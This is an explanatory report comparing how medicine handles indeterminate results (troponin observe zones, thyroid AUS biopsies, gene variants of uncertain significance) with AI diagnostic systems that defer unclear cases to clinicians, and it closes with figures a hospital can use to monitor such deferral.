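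Doctors can still learn about a patient's risk from an indeterminate result after later tests rule out a heart attack. Lehmacher, Toprak and colleagues followed 2,514 patients for three years in *Diagnostic validation and prognostic implications of serial 0/1/3h stratification* (2026). Patients for whom the pathway ruled out a heart attack only at three hours had about twice the risk of major cardiac events, and about four times the risk of death, as those for whom it did so immediately. If both groups leave hospital with the same note, "heart attack ruled out", their family doctors won't know which patients have the higher risk.

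### Thyroid samples of undetermined significance

To check a lump in the thyroid for cancer, a doctor draws out cells with a fine needle and a pathologist examines them. Since 2008, pathologists have reported the results under the six-category Bethesda system. Category III, atypia of undetermined significance (AUS), is for cells that look somewhat abnormal but not abnormal enough for a more serious category. The system separates these ambiguous samples from those with too few usable cells, which have their own category.

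The first edition of the Bethesda system called AUS a category of last resort and advised laboratories to use it for no more than about 7% of samples. The second edition, in 2017, raised the limit to 10%. Even so, *Thyroid Nodules with Nuclear Atypia of Undetermined Significance (AUS-Nuclear)* reports that centres differ several-fold in how often pathologists use AUS and in how many of the AUS nodules are cancerous. *Surgical Outcome and Malignant Risk Factors in Patients With Thyroid Nodule* reports that use of AUS rose significantly after the Bethesda system came in.

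Nobody knows the exact cancer rate, because only surgery gives a definite answer and many patients do not have it. The third edition, published in 2023, gives an average of 22%, with a range of 13% to 30%, while some recent studies report 31% to 47%. A Finnish laboratory's results help explain the gap. Huhtamella and Kholová (2019), in *Thyroid Bethesda Category AUS/FLUS in Our Microscopes*, followed 252 patients with an AUS result. Of these, 118 had surgery, which found cancer in 37, or 31% of those who had surgery and 15% of all the patients. The higher figure is probably too high, because surgeons tend to operate on the more suspicious nodules. The lower figure is correct only if nobody who avoided surgery had cancer.

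The usual next step is another needle biopsy, but *Predictors of Malignancy in Thyroid Nodules Classified as Bethesda Category III* notes that about a third of repeat samples come back as AUS again. In the Finnish group, 46 patients had surgery after two AUS results and four after three. A second sample helps if the first caught unrepresentative cells, but if the nodule looks ambiguous, the second is likely to be ambiguous too.

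Molecular tests add a different kind of evidence by looking for mutations or patterns of gene activity in the sample. In a randomised trial of two such tests (Livhits et al., 2021), 49% of patients with indeterminate nodules avoided diagnostic surgery. The trial included category IV nodules as well as AUS. A suspicious result was less decisive, since only between half and two-thirds of those nodules proved cancerous. Most patients with a reassuring result kept their thyroid, so any cancers the tests missed could take years to appear.

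### Why pathologists overuse the category

*A Novel Scoring System for AUS Thyroid Nodule* attributes the extensive use of AUS partly to a lack of established standards and to pathologists interpreting the same features differently. Incentives may also contribute. A pathologist who calls a cancer "benign" may be held responsible, while the patient bears most of the burden of a needless second biopsy. Under Chow's rule, a pathologist who bears only part of the burden of declining to classify a nodule will decline too often.

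Suppose two laboratories each examine the same 1,000 samples. These numbers are invented:

| | AUS results | Cancers among them | Cancer rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory A | 70 | 18 | 26% |
| Laboratory B | 200 | 22 | 11% |

Laboratory B's pathologists also classify as AUS 130 samples that laboratory A's call benign. This avoids false reassurance for four more patients with cancer, but it also sends 126 patients without cancer for further tests. If all 130 have a repeat biopsy and a third of the results are AUS again, about 43 people still have no answer. An AUS result from laboratory B should also worry a surgeon less than one from laboratory A. The *2023 European Thyroid Association Clinical Practice Guidelines for thyroid nodule management* (2023) therefore recommend that centres calculate their own cancer risk for each category.

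A ceiling on the AUS rate would make laboratory B reconsider its habits, but a laboratory could also meet it by guessing. A specialist laboratory that receives a hospital's hardest cases will also have a higher AUS rate, with good reason. Some pathologists have proposed comparing the number of AUS results with the number of malignant ones instead, which partly allows for differences between laboratories' patients.

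The third edition of the Bethesda system also divides AUS into "AUS-nuclear", which means the cell nuclei look abnormal, and "AUS-other", which covers the remaining reasons. According to *Thyroid Nodules with Nuclear Atypia of Undetermined Significance (AUS-Nuclear)*, nodules with abnormal nuclei are twice as likely to be malignant. Pathologists could already see whether the nuclei were abnormal, but doctors who received their reports could not learn this from the single category.

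### Gene variants of uncertain significance

Genetic laboratories sort variants into five categories: benign, likely benign, uncertain significance, likely pathogenic and pathogenic. Under American standards from 2015, "likely" means more than 90% certain. A **variant of uncertain significance** (VUS) can therefore have anywhere from about a 10% to a 90% chance of causing disease. That range is far wider than any in the worked example, and patients usually see only the label, without a number.

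Such results are common. Chen and colleagues reported in 2023 that 41% of about 1.7 million people who had genetic tests for inherited disease had at least one VUS. Some genes have a higher share of VUS than others. *Lynch Syndrome as a Spectrum of Four Distinct Genetic Disorders* examines genes behind an inherited risk of bowel and other cancers, using December 2025 data from ClinVar, a public database of variants. VUS made up 12.1% of the entries for one gene and 33.6% for another, probably because near-copies of the second gene elsewhere in the genome make it hard to read.

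A VUS stays uncertain until someone finds new evidence, such as relatives who have both the variant and the disease, or a laboratory experiment on the protein. This can take years. *The effects of genomic germline variant reclassification on clinical cancer care* followed 1,816 variants in cancer genes, including some that laboratories had called pathogenic. Laboratories reclassified 17.3% of them, after a median of 3.55 years (range 63 days to 20.2 years). About 90% of the changes were downgrades towards benign.

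*A multicenter study of clinical impact of variant of uncertain significance reclassification* covered 2,715 people with a VUS at four American cancer centres. Only 8.1% had a variant reclassified, and the rate ranged from 4.8% to 20.2% across centres. Of the reclassified variants, 11.3% became findings that doctors could act on, which is roughly one for every 100 people with a VUS.

The direction of reclassification depends on the gene and the evidence. *Reassessment of FBN1 variants of uncertain significance using updated ClinGen guidance* applied new rules to 72 variants in the gene behind Marfan syndrome, a disorder of connective tissue, and reclassified at least 41 as pathogenic or likely pathogenic. A doctor who had learned from cancer genes that a VUS is nearly always harmless would have been wrong about these.

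In the meantime, people misread the label. The 2015 standards advise against basing clinical decisions on a VUS, but in a survey by Kurian and colleagues (2017), about half of the surgeons who treated relatively few breast cancer patients said they managed patients with a VUS in the main breast cancer genes the same way as patients with a pathogenic mutation. Misreading a VUS as benign can leave someone who needs extra screening without it.

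### Unequal rates by ancestry

A variant that many healthy people carry is unlikely to cause a rare, serious disease, so laboratories rely heavily on how common a variant is in healthy people when they judge it. *ClinVar and HGMD genomic variant classification accuracy has improved over time* points out that large sequencing projects have included too few people without European ancestry, so laboratories have less evidence about variants that are more common in other populations.

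The effect on reclassification is less consistent. In the study of four cancer centres, Black patients were 13.6% of the sample but 19.0% of those with a reclassified variant. Asian patients were 6.3% of the sample and 3.5% of those reclassified, while white and Hispanic patients were reclassified roughly in proportion to their numbers. A high rate could mean that laboratories are correcting an earlier lack of data, or that more of the original results were poor. A low rate could mean that the original results were sound, or that nobody has gathered the evidence to revise them. Pleasant, Boggan and colleagues (2025) also caution, in *Reclassification of variants of uncertain significance by race, ethnicity, and ancestry*, that the tendency for variants in breast cancer genes to move towards benign was found in people of European ancestry and may not hold for others.

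### Dividing the uncertain variants

Some laboratories already divide variants of uncertain significance (VUS) into low, middle and high subclasses. *Distinct rates of VUS reclassification are observed when subclassifying VUS* pooled data from four of them. No variant in the low subclass was later reclassified as pathogenic or likely pathogenic for a single-gene disease. One laboratory, Baylor Genetics, leaves low-subclass variants out of its reports on inherited cancer unless a doctor asks for them.

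The Marfan study also found that the subclasses carried information:

| Subclass | Variants | Later pathogenic or likely pathogenic |
|---|---|---|
| High | 32 | 25 (78%) |
| Middle | 25 | 15 (60%) |
| Low | 10 | 1 (10%) |

One low-subclass variant did move up here, so the record of the four laboratories does not guarantee that such variants will stay low, especially when the rules for weighing evidence change. Leaving low-subclass variants off a report spares many patients needless worry, but the laboratory should keep them on file, because neither the patient nor the doctor will know to ask about them later.

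Subclasses could also help clinics decide where to look for more evidence. Testing a patient's relatives makes more sense for a variant with an 80% chance of being harmful than for one with a 12% chance, but a clinic cannot tell which is which if both are labeled only "uncertain."

### Next steps and time limits

| | Troponin "observe" | Thyroid AUS | VUS |
|---|---|---|---|
| How common | 21–37% of patients | Ceiling of 10% of samples, often exceeded | 41% of people tested |
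| Serious outcome | Heart attack in 7–15% | Cancer in perhaps 15–30% | Differs widely by gene |
| Next step | Third blood test | Repeat biopsy or molecular test | Often none |
| Usual time to an answer | Hours | Weeks or months | Years, if ever |

The comparison partly supports the hypothesis. Troponin results in the observe zone come with the clearest instructions and are resolved fastest, while a variant of uncertain significance (VUS) can remain unresolved in a patient's record for decades. But the instructions can't fully explain this difference, because troponin levels change within hours and evidence about a rare variant takes much longer to accumulate.

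Randomised trials provide a better test of the time limit, and their results are mixed. In the PRESC1SE-MI trial (European Society of Cardiology, 2026), 20 hospitals in 11 countries began repeating the troponin test after one hour instead of three. Across 67,624 visits, the faster pathway was as safe, but the median stay in the emergency department was 309 minutes under both. The trial's co-leader suggested that specialist reviews, admission procedures and free beds may affect length of stay more. A pooled analysis of five trials also found that the faster pathway did not shorten stays. By contrast, *Health Care Resource Utilization for Patients With Suspected Myocardial Infarction*, an analysis of a trial with 32,608 American patients, found that the one-hour pathway reduced both cardiac testing and time in the department, although patients were no more likely to go home directly.

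An Australian trial, RAPID-TnT, gives a reason for caution. Doctors using the one-hour pathway saw exact troponin values down to 5, while doctors using the three-hour pathway could not distinguish values of 29 or less. The one-hour pathway shortened the median stay by an hour. But Lambrakis, Papendick and colleagues (2021) found in *Late Outcomes of the RAPID-TnT Randomized Controlled Trial* that, among patients who started at 29 or below, 3.7% had died or had a heart attack within a year under the one-hour pathway, compared with 2.3% under the three-hour pathway. The difference across all patients could be due to chance, and the trial changed speed and detail together, so the effect of either one is unclear. For patients who started at 29 or below, doctors who saw the exact values ordered invasive scans of the coronary arteries more often, without any sign of better outcomes.

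A specific next step can also fail because it adds too little information. Repeat thyroid biopsies often give the same result as the first, whereas molecular tests let many patients avoid surgery. Even a detailed new test may not help if it rarely improves treatment. *AIR-STEMI, PRESC1SE-MI and TARGET CTA Highlight Critical Care Cardiology Science* (American College of Cardiology, 2026) reports a trial in which routine coronary CT scans did not reduce later heart attacks or cardiovascular deaths among patients whose doctors had already ruled out a heart attack.

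Leaving a case unresolved is sometimes the right decision. A doctor who ignores a variant of uncertain significance (VUS) in a cancer gene and bases screening on family history will usually do little harm, because few of these variants turn out to be dangerous. A deadline for classifying them would force laboratories to guess, much as the European three-hour rule forces an answer for every patient. Laboratories could instead set a date for rechecking the evidence and name someone to contact the patient if the classification changes.

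## AI systems that pass unclear cases to experts

Researchers can use old records to test what would happen if an AI system passed fewer cases to experts, whereas a hospital cannot easily find out what would have happened if its pathologists had called half as many thyroid samples indeterminate. The researchers take past cases for which they know the system's score, the clinician's decision and the true diagnosis. They use a rule to choose which cases the system decides, keep the clinician's decision for the rest, and count the errors. Much of the evidence on deferral comes from such simulations, which assume that clinicians would decide the same way if they received only the unclear cases.

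### Early simulations in breast and tuberculosis screening

In the German breast screening programme, two radiologists independently read each mammogram. Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, simulated giving one of these radiologists an AI system that scores each examination for signs of cancer. The system classes examinations that score below a lower threshold as normal and those above an upper threshold as suspicious, and it refers the rest to the radiologist. Vara, which developed the system, funded the study.

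Working alone, the system was less accurate than the average radiologist, with a sensitivity of 84.6% against 87.2% and a specificity of 91.3% against 93.4%. The two combined had higher sensitivity and specificity than either alone. A less accurate reader can improve a more accurate one's results if it decides only the cases it reads better. However, the simulation assumes that the radiologist accepts every confident decision the system makes. It also includes only cancers that screening had detected, so it doesn't measure how the system handles cancers that both radiologists missed.

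Later the same year, Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*, presented CoDoC, which learns when to rely on an existing AI system and when to rely on the clinician. *Nature Medicine* published the study in 2023. Many of the researchers worked at Google or DeepMind. CoDoC needs only the AI system's scores, so a hospital can add it to a commercial product that it has no right to alter. It works in four steps:

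1. Collect past cases with the AI system's score, the clinician's decision and the confirmed diagnosis.
2. For each score, estimate how often the system and the clinician are right, separately for people with and without the disease. Smooth these estimates across neighbouring scores, because few cases share exactly the same one.
3. Choose how much a missed disease matters compared with a false alarm.
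4. Defer at the scores where the clinician then has the advantage.

The table shows some results from both studies. Each arrow runs from the result without deferral to the result with it.

| Simulation | Compared with | Left to clinicians | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German mammograms (Leibig and colleagues) | One radiologist | Up to 37% | 87.2% → 89.8% | 93.4% → 94.3% |
| UK mammograms (CoDoC) | Two radiologists, with a third opinion if needed | About a third | 67.6% → 68.3% | 96.1% → 96.9% |
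| UK mammograms (CoDoC) | One radiologist | 15% | 62.7% → 64.4% | 92.8% → 96.5% |
| Chest X-rays for tuberculosis (CoDoC) | One commercial AI system alone | 26% | 89.7% → 89.2% | 62.7% → 67.7% |

Sensitivity is lower in the UK rows because that study also counted cancers that doctors diagnosed up to 39 months after the mammogram.

Dvijotham and colleagues describe the arrangement in the third row as more accurate than double reading, at 15% of one radiologist's workload. Its specificity was slightly higher than double reading's, but its sensitivity was 3.2 points lower, equivalent to missing about 13 more of the 414 women with cancer. Their statistical tests allowed for a loss of up to five points.

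The tuberculosis data came from three screening centres in Dhaka, where radiologists and five commercial AI systems had read the same X-rays. Deferral improved three of the systems but not the two most accurate ones. To test whether a better rule would work, the researchers let CoDoC train on the test cases themselves and defer in up to ten separate ranges of scores. Even with this advantage, it gained almost nothing. The radiologists had lower sensitivity and specificity than both systems, and they did not do much better on the X-rays in any range of scores.

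### Mammography screening in practice

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of a later version of the German system in use. Some of its authors worked for Vara. The study, called PRAIM, was prospective but not randomised and covered 461,818 women at 12 sites. The software tagged 56.7% of examinations "normal" and identified 1.5% as highly suspicious. It left the other 42% untagged, and these were in effect the unclear cases.

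Radiologists still read every examination. If one of them judged a highly suspicious examination to be normal, the software displayed an alert and marked the area of concern. Radiologists detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it. They recalled 37.4 women per 1,000 for more tests with AI and 38.3 without it. More than half of the extra cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells inside the milk ducts that may never become dangerous.

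These rates depend on a large statistical adjustment. Radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the AI software, and some used it for the examinations tagged "normal" and then switched to their usual software for the rest. Before the researchers corrected for this and for differences between radiologists, the recall rate was higher with AI (44.5 per 1,000) than without it (38.4 per 1,000).

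Sweden's randomised MASAI trial also used an AI score to allocate radiologists' time, but it had no category for unclear cases. The software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10, and the risk band determined the number of readers, with one radiologist for scores of 1 to 9 and two for a score of 10. A score of 10 meant that the software rated cancer as relatively likely, not that its assessment was uncertain, so a mammogram it assessed badly could score 4 and get one reader. Radiologists also saw the scores, and the software marked suspicious areas on mammograms scoring 8 or more, so the trial tested these aids together with the allocation rule.

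Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026) report the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. An interval cancer is one diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due.

| | With AI | Two readers without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
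| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that radiologists had 44% less reading to do with AI support. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) attributes a 12% reduction in interval cancers to AI, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The trial met its goal of showing that AI would not raise the rate by more than 20%.

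The statistical evidence for the gain in sensitivity is stronger, but most of the gain comes from finding more cancers at screening rather than from having fewer interval cancers afterwards. If interval cancers had stayed at 93, the extra detections alone would have raised sensitivity to 78.4%. Some of the 76 extra cancers might have been safely left until the next screening or might never have caused harm. The trial also used only one AI system and one type of mammography machine, in one country.

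*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, pools three prospective trials, including *MASAI*, but advises against combining them because their research questions differed. In the other two, AI replaced one of two radiologists or supported a radiologist who read alone. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) describes another trial, which will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years.

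### Two systems from 2026

A deferral rule is harder to apply in emergency triage than in mammography because the records are often incomplete. *CRS-Triage* (Qiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a system designed for incomplete records. It predicts one of five triage levels twice, once from data such as vital signs and means of arrival, and once from the text of the patient's main complaint. It combines the two predictions and calculates a confidence score from seven quantities, which reflect how many of the important readings are present, how certain the predictions are and how far they disagree. If the score is below a cut-off, staff decide. Training penalises under-triage three times as heavily as over-triage.

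The researchers tested the system retrospectively on two sets of emergency records, one of which covers 418,100 visits. This table gives the results when the system deferred 20% of patients. The last row is calculated from the other two.

| Patients the model under-triaged | MIMIC-IV-ED records | MC-MED records |
|---|---|---|
| All patients, with no deferral | 9.6% | 11.2% |
| The 80% it kept | 4.7% | 5.3% |
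| The 20% it deferred, had it decided them | 29% | 35% |

The rule is good at finding the model's mistakes, but a simpler rule based on the expected cost of errors did nearly as well. Of the patients the simpler rule kept in the first set of records, 5.1% were under-triaged. The study does not test how well anyone would triage the deferred patients, and could hardly do so with these records, because the "correct" level is the one hospital staff assigned at the time, so staff would be right by definition.

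CRS-Triage also discards information that a nurse could use. It checks whether readings are missing and whether the complaint conflicts with the vital signs, but it outputs only "defer" in both cases. A hospital could easily display the reason.

*ConfTriage* (Islam, Abdaljalil and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to judge whether lung nodules on CT scans were malignant. A program writes a standard description of each nodule from radiologists' ratings of features such as margin and texture. The model reads the description and states its confidence, and a correction fitted on other cases converts this confidence into a probability. If the probability is between 22% and 78%, the case goes to a second AI system that examines the images, not to a person.

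In a retrospective test on 955 nodules, the language model sent 23.5% of cases to the image system. Accuracy was 83.0% for the language model alone, 85.1% for the image system alone and 86.9% for the two together. The image system alone had a higher AUROC than the combination (0.933 against 0.920), so the combination's main advantage is that about three-quarters of cases do not need an image model, although a radiologist must still rate those nodules.

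Because the range is centred on 50% and not on an action threshold, a nodule with a 20% chance of malignancy counts as benign and gets no second look, although many doctors would want one. The researchers also left out nodules whose median rating was at the midpoint of the radiologists' five-point malignancy scale, so the test excludes the cases that seem to fit an unclear category best. For the remaining nodules, the reference answer was the radiologists' opinion, not a biopsy result.

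### What people do with a deferred case

Bondi, Koster and colleagues tested what to tell experts when an AI system defers a case to them in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2022), using wildlife conservation data. They varied whether participants learned that the system had deferred and whether they saw its prediction. Telling participants about the deferral without showing them the prediction significantly improved their accuracy.

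Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky reached a different conclusion in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025), which reports an online fact-checking experiment. Participants gave the AI system's predictions too little weight, mainly because they were overconfident in their own judgment, and they made less effort when the system was confident. The best policy in the paper's analysis automates the cases where the system is confident and gives people the uncertain ones, along with the system's prediction. Nearly all the benefit came from automation, and disclosing the prediction added almost nothing.

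The two studies reach different conclusions about whether to show experts the prediction, but neither suggests that a hospital would lose much by hiding it. Predictions are least informative in the cases a system defers. In the MC-MED records, CRS-Triage would have chosen the wrong level for about 69% of the patients it deferred, so a nurse who relied on its answer would usually be wrong. Neither experiment used clinicians, though, and an expert might benefit from knowing which finding made the system uncertain.

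PRAIM offers a compromise, because the alert appears only after the radiologist has made an independent judgment. Radiologists saw 2,233 alerts and accepted 1,077 of them, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Eisemann and colleagues plan to use two to three years of follow-up to find out how many of the rejected alerts were correct.

Deferral also changes the mix of cases that experts see. In PRAIM, screening detected cancer in 6.2 of every 1,000 women, and in 14.2 of every 1,000 whose examinations the software did not tag "normal". Radiologists who read only that second group would find cancer more than twice as often as they do now, which might keep them alert or lead them to recall more healthy women. Simulations that reuse old decisions cannot capture either effect.

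### How deferral can fail

The tuberculosis study shows that experts may add nothing. Based on the earlier table, deferring cases in the MIMIC-IV-ED records would beat letting CRS-Triage decide everything if staff under-triaged fewer than 29% of the deferred patients, which should be easy to achieve. But in most emergency departments a nurse already triages everyone, so a hospital needs to know whether combining the model with staff would beat nurse triage alone.

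Experts can become overloaded even if the patients don't change. When Islam and colleagues used the language model's stated confidence without correcting it, 34.5% of cases were deferred, compared with 23.5% after correction at the same cut-off. A hospital whose correction stopped working could therefore see referrals rise by 47%. Suppose all referrals go to one expert who takes ten minutes per case on average and is busy 60% of the time before the rise. By the formula used earlier for patients seen in arrival order, the average wait would rise from 15 minutes to about 76. An extra hour makes no difference to a mammogram, but for an emergency patient it could cancel the benefit of a better decision.

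AI systems will defer some groups of patients to experts more often than others, and this is not always unfair. CoDoC deferred more women over 70, without knowing anyone's age, because their scores more often fell in the range where radiologists did better. This recovered much of the accuracy that the AI system lost in this group, though radiologists alone still did at least as well. In CRS-Triage, a short complaint lowers the confidence score. Patients who speak little of the local language may have shorter notes, so they could be deferred more often and wait longer, even when their vital signs make the triage level obvious. Equal deferral rates are the wrong target because the harm depends on what happens after deferral.

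Deferral can also easily make a system look better than it is. A developer can usually lower the error rate on the cases a system keeps by having it defer more, much as a pathologist can avoid false reassurance by overusing the indeterminate category. In the MIMIC-IV-ED records, under-triage appears to halve, from 9.6% to 4.7%, when deferred patients are excluded. But if staff under-triaged 15% of the deferred patients, the rate among all patients would be 6.8%. Choosing the cut-off after seeing the results has a similar effect. Islam and colleagues chose theirs using the same predictions on which they report accuracy, so the gain may be smaller for new patients.

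### Figures for a hospital to monitor

| Problem | What to measure | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Experts do no better | Errors by the expert, and by the system's hidden answer, on the same deferred cases | The expert's error rate is not lower |
| Overload | Deferred cases per shift, multiplied by expert minutes per case | The total approaches the time available |
| Delay | Time from deferral to decision for the slowest tenth of cases, and patients who deteriorate while waiting | Cases pass their time limit |
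| Unequal treatment | Share deferred, waiting time and final errors by age, sex, ethnicity and language | One group waits longer or has more errors |
| Errors hidden by deferral | Errors per 1,000 patients, deferred or not, reported next to the share deferred | Errors fall among kept cases but not overall |
| Confident mistakes | Later outcomes of the cases the system kept | Serious cases appear among those it cleared |

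The first row requires the system to store its own answer to every deferred case, even if nobody sees it at the time. The hospital can then also check whether the system defers the right cases. In *Improving the Reliability of Medical Diagnostic Models through Rule-Based Decision Deferral* (2023), Bereska, Marquering and colleagues found that 17 of 31 deferred decisions would have been wrong. If that share were close to the system's ordinary error rate, the deferral rule would be no better than picking cases at random.

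A hospital can see the share of cases in each category on the first day, though outcomes can take months. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a trial run that tested Google's mammography system on 9,266 cases at 12 British sites without affecting anyone's care. The new cases differed enough from the earlier data that the cut-point needed recalibrating. A hospital can do a similar trial run before it lets a system defer cases to experts, and repeat it after each software update.

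Confident mistakes are the hardest to detect, because no expert looks at the cases a system decides alone. In PRAIM, radiologists using AI found 20 cancers among 154,891 examinations that the software had tagged "normal". If a screening programme had radiologists read only a random 5% of these examinations, they would read about 7,700 and could expect to find one cancer. When the outcome is this rare, a programme also needs to link its records to later cancer diagnoses, which may take years to appear.
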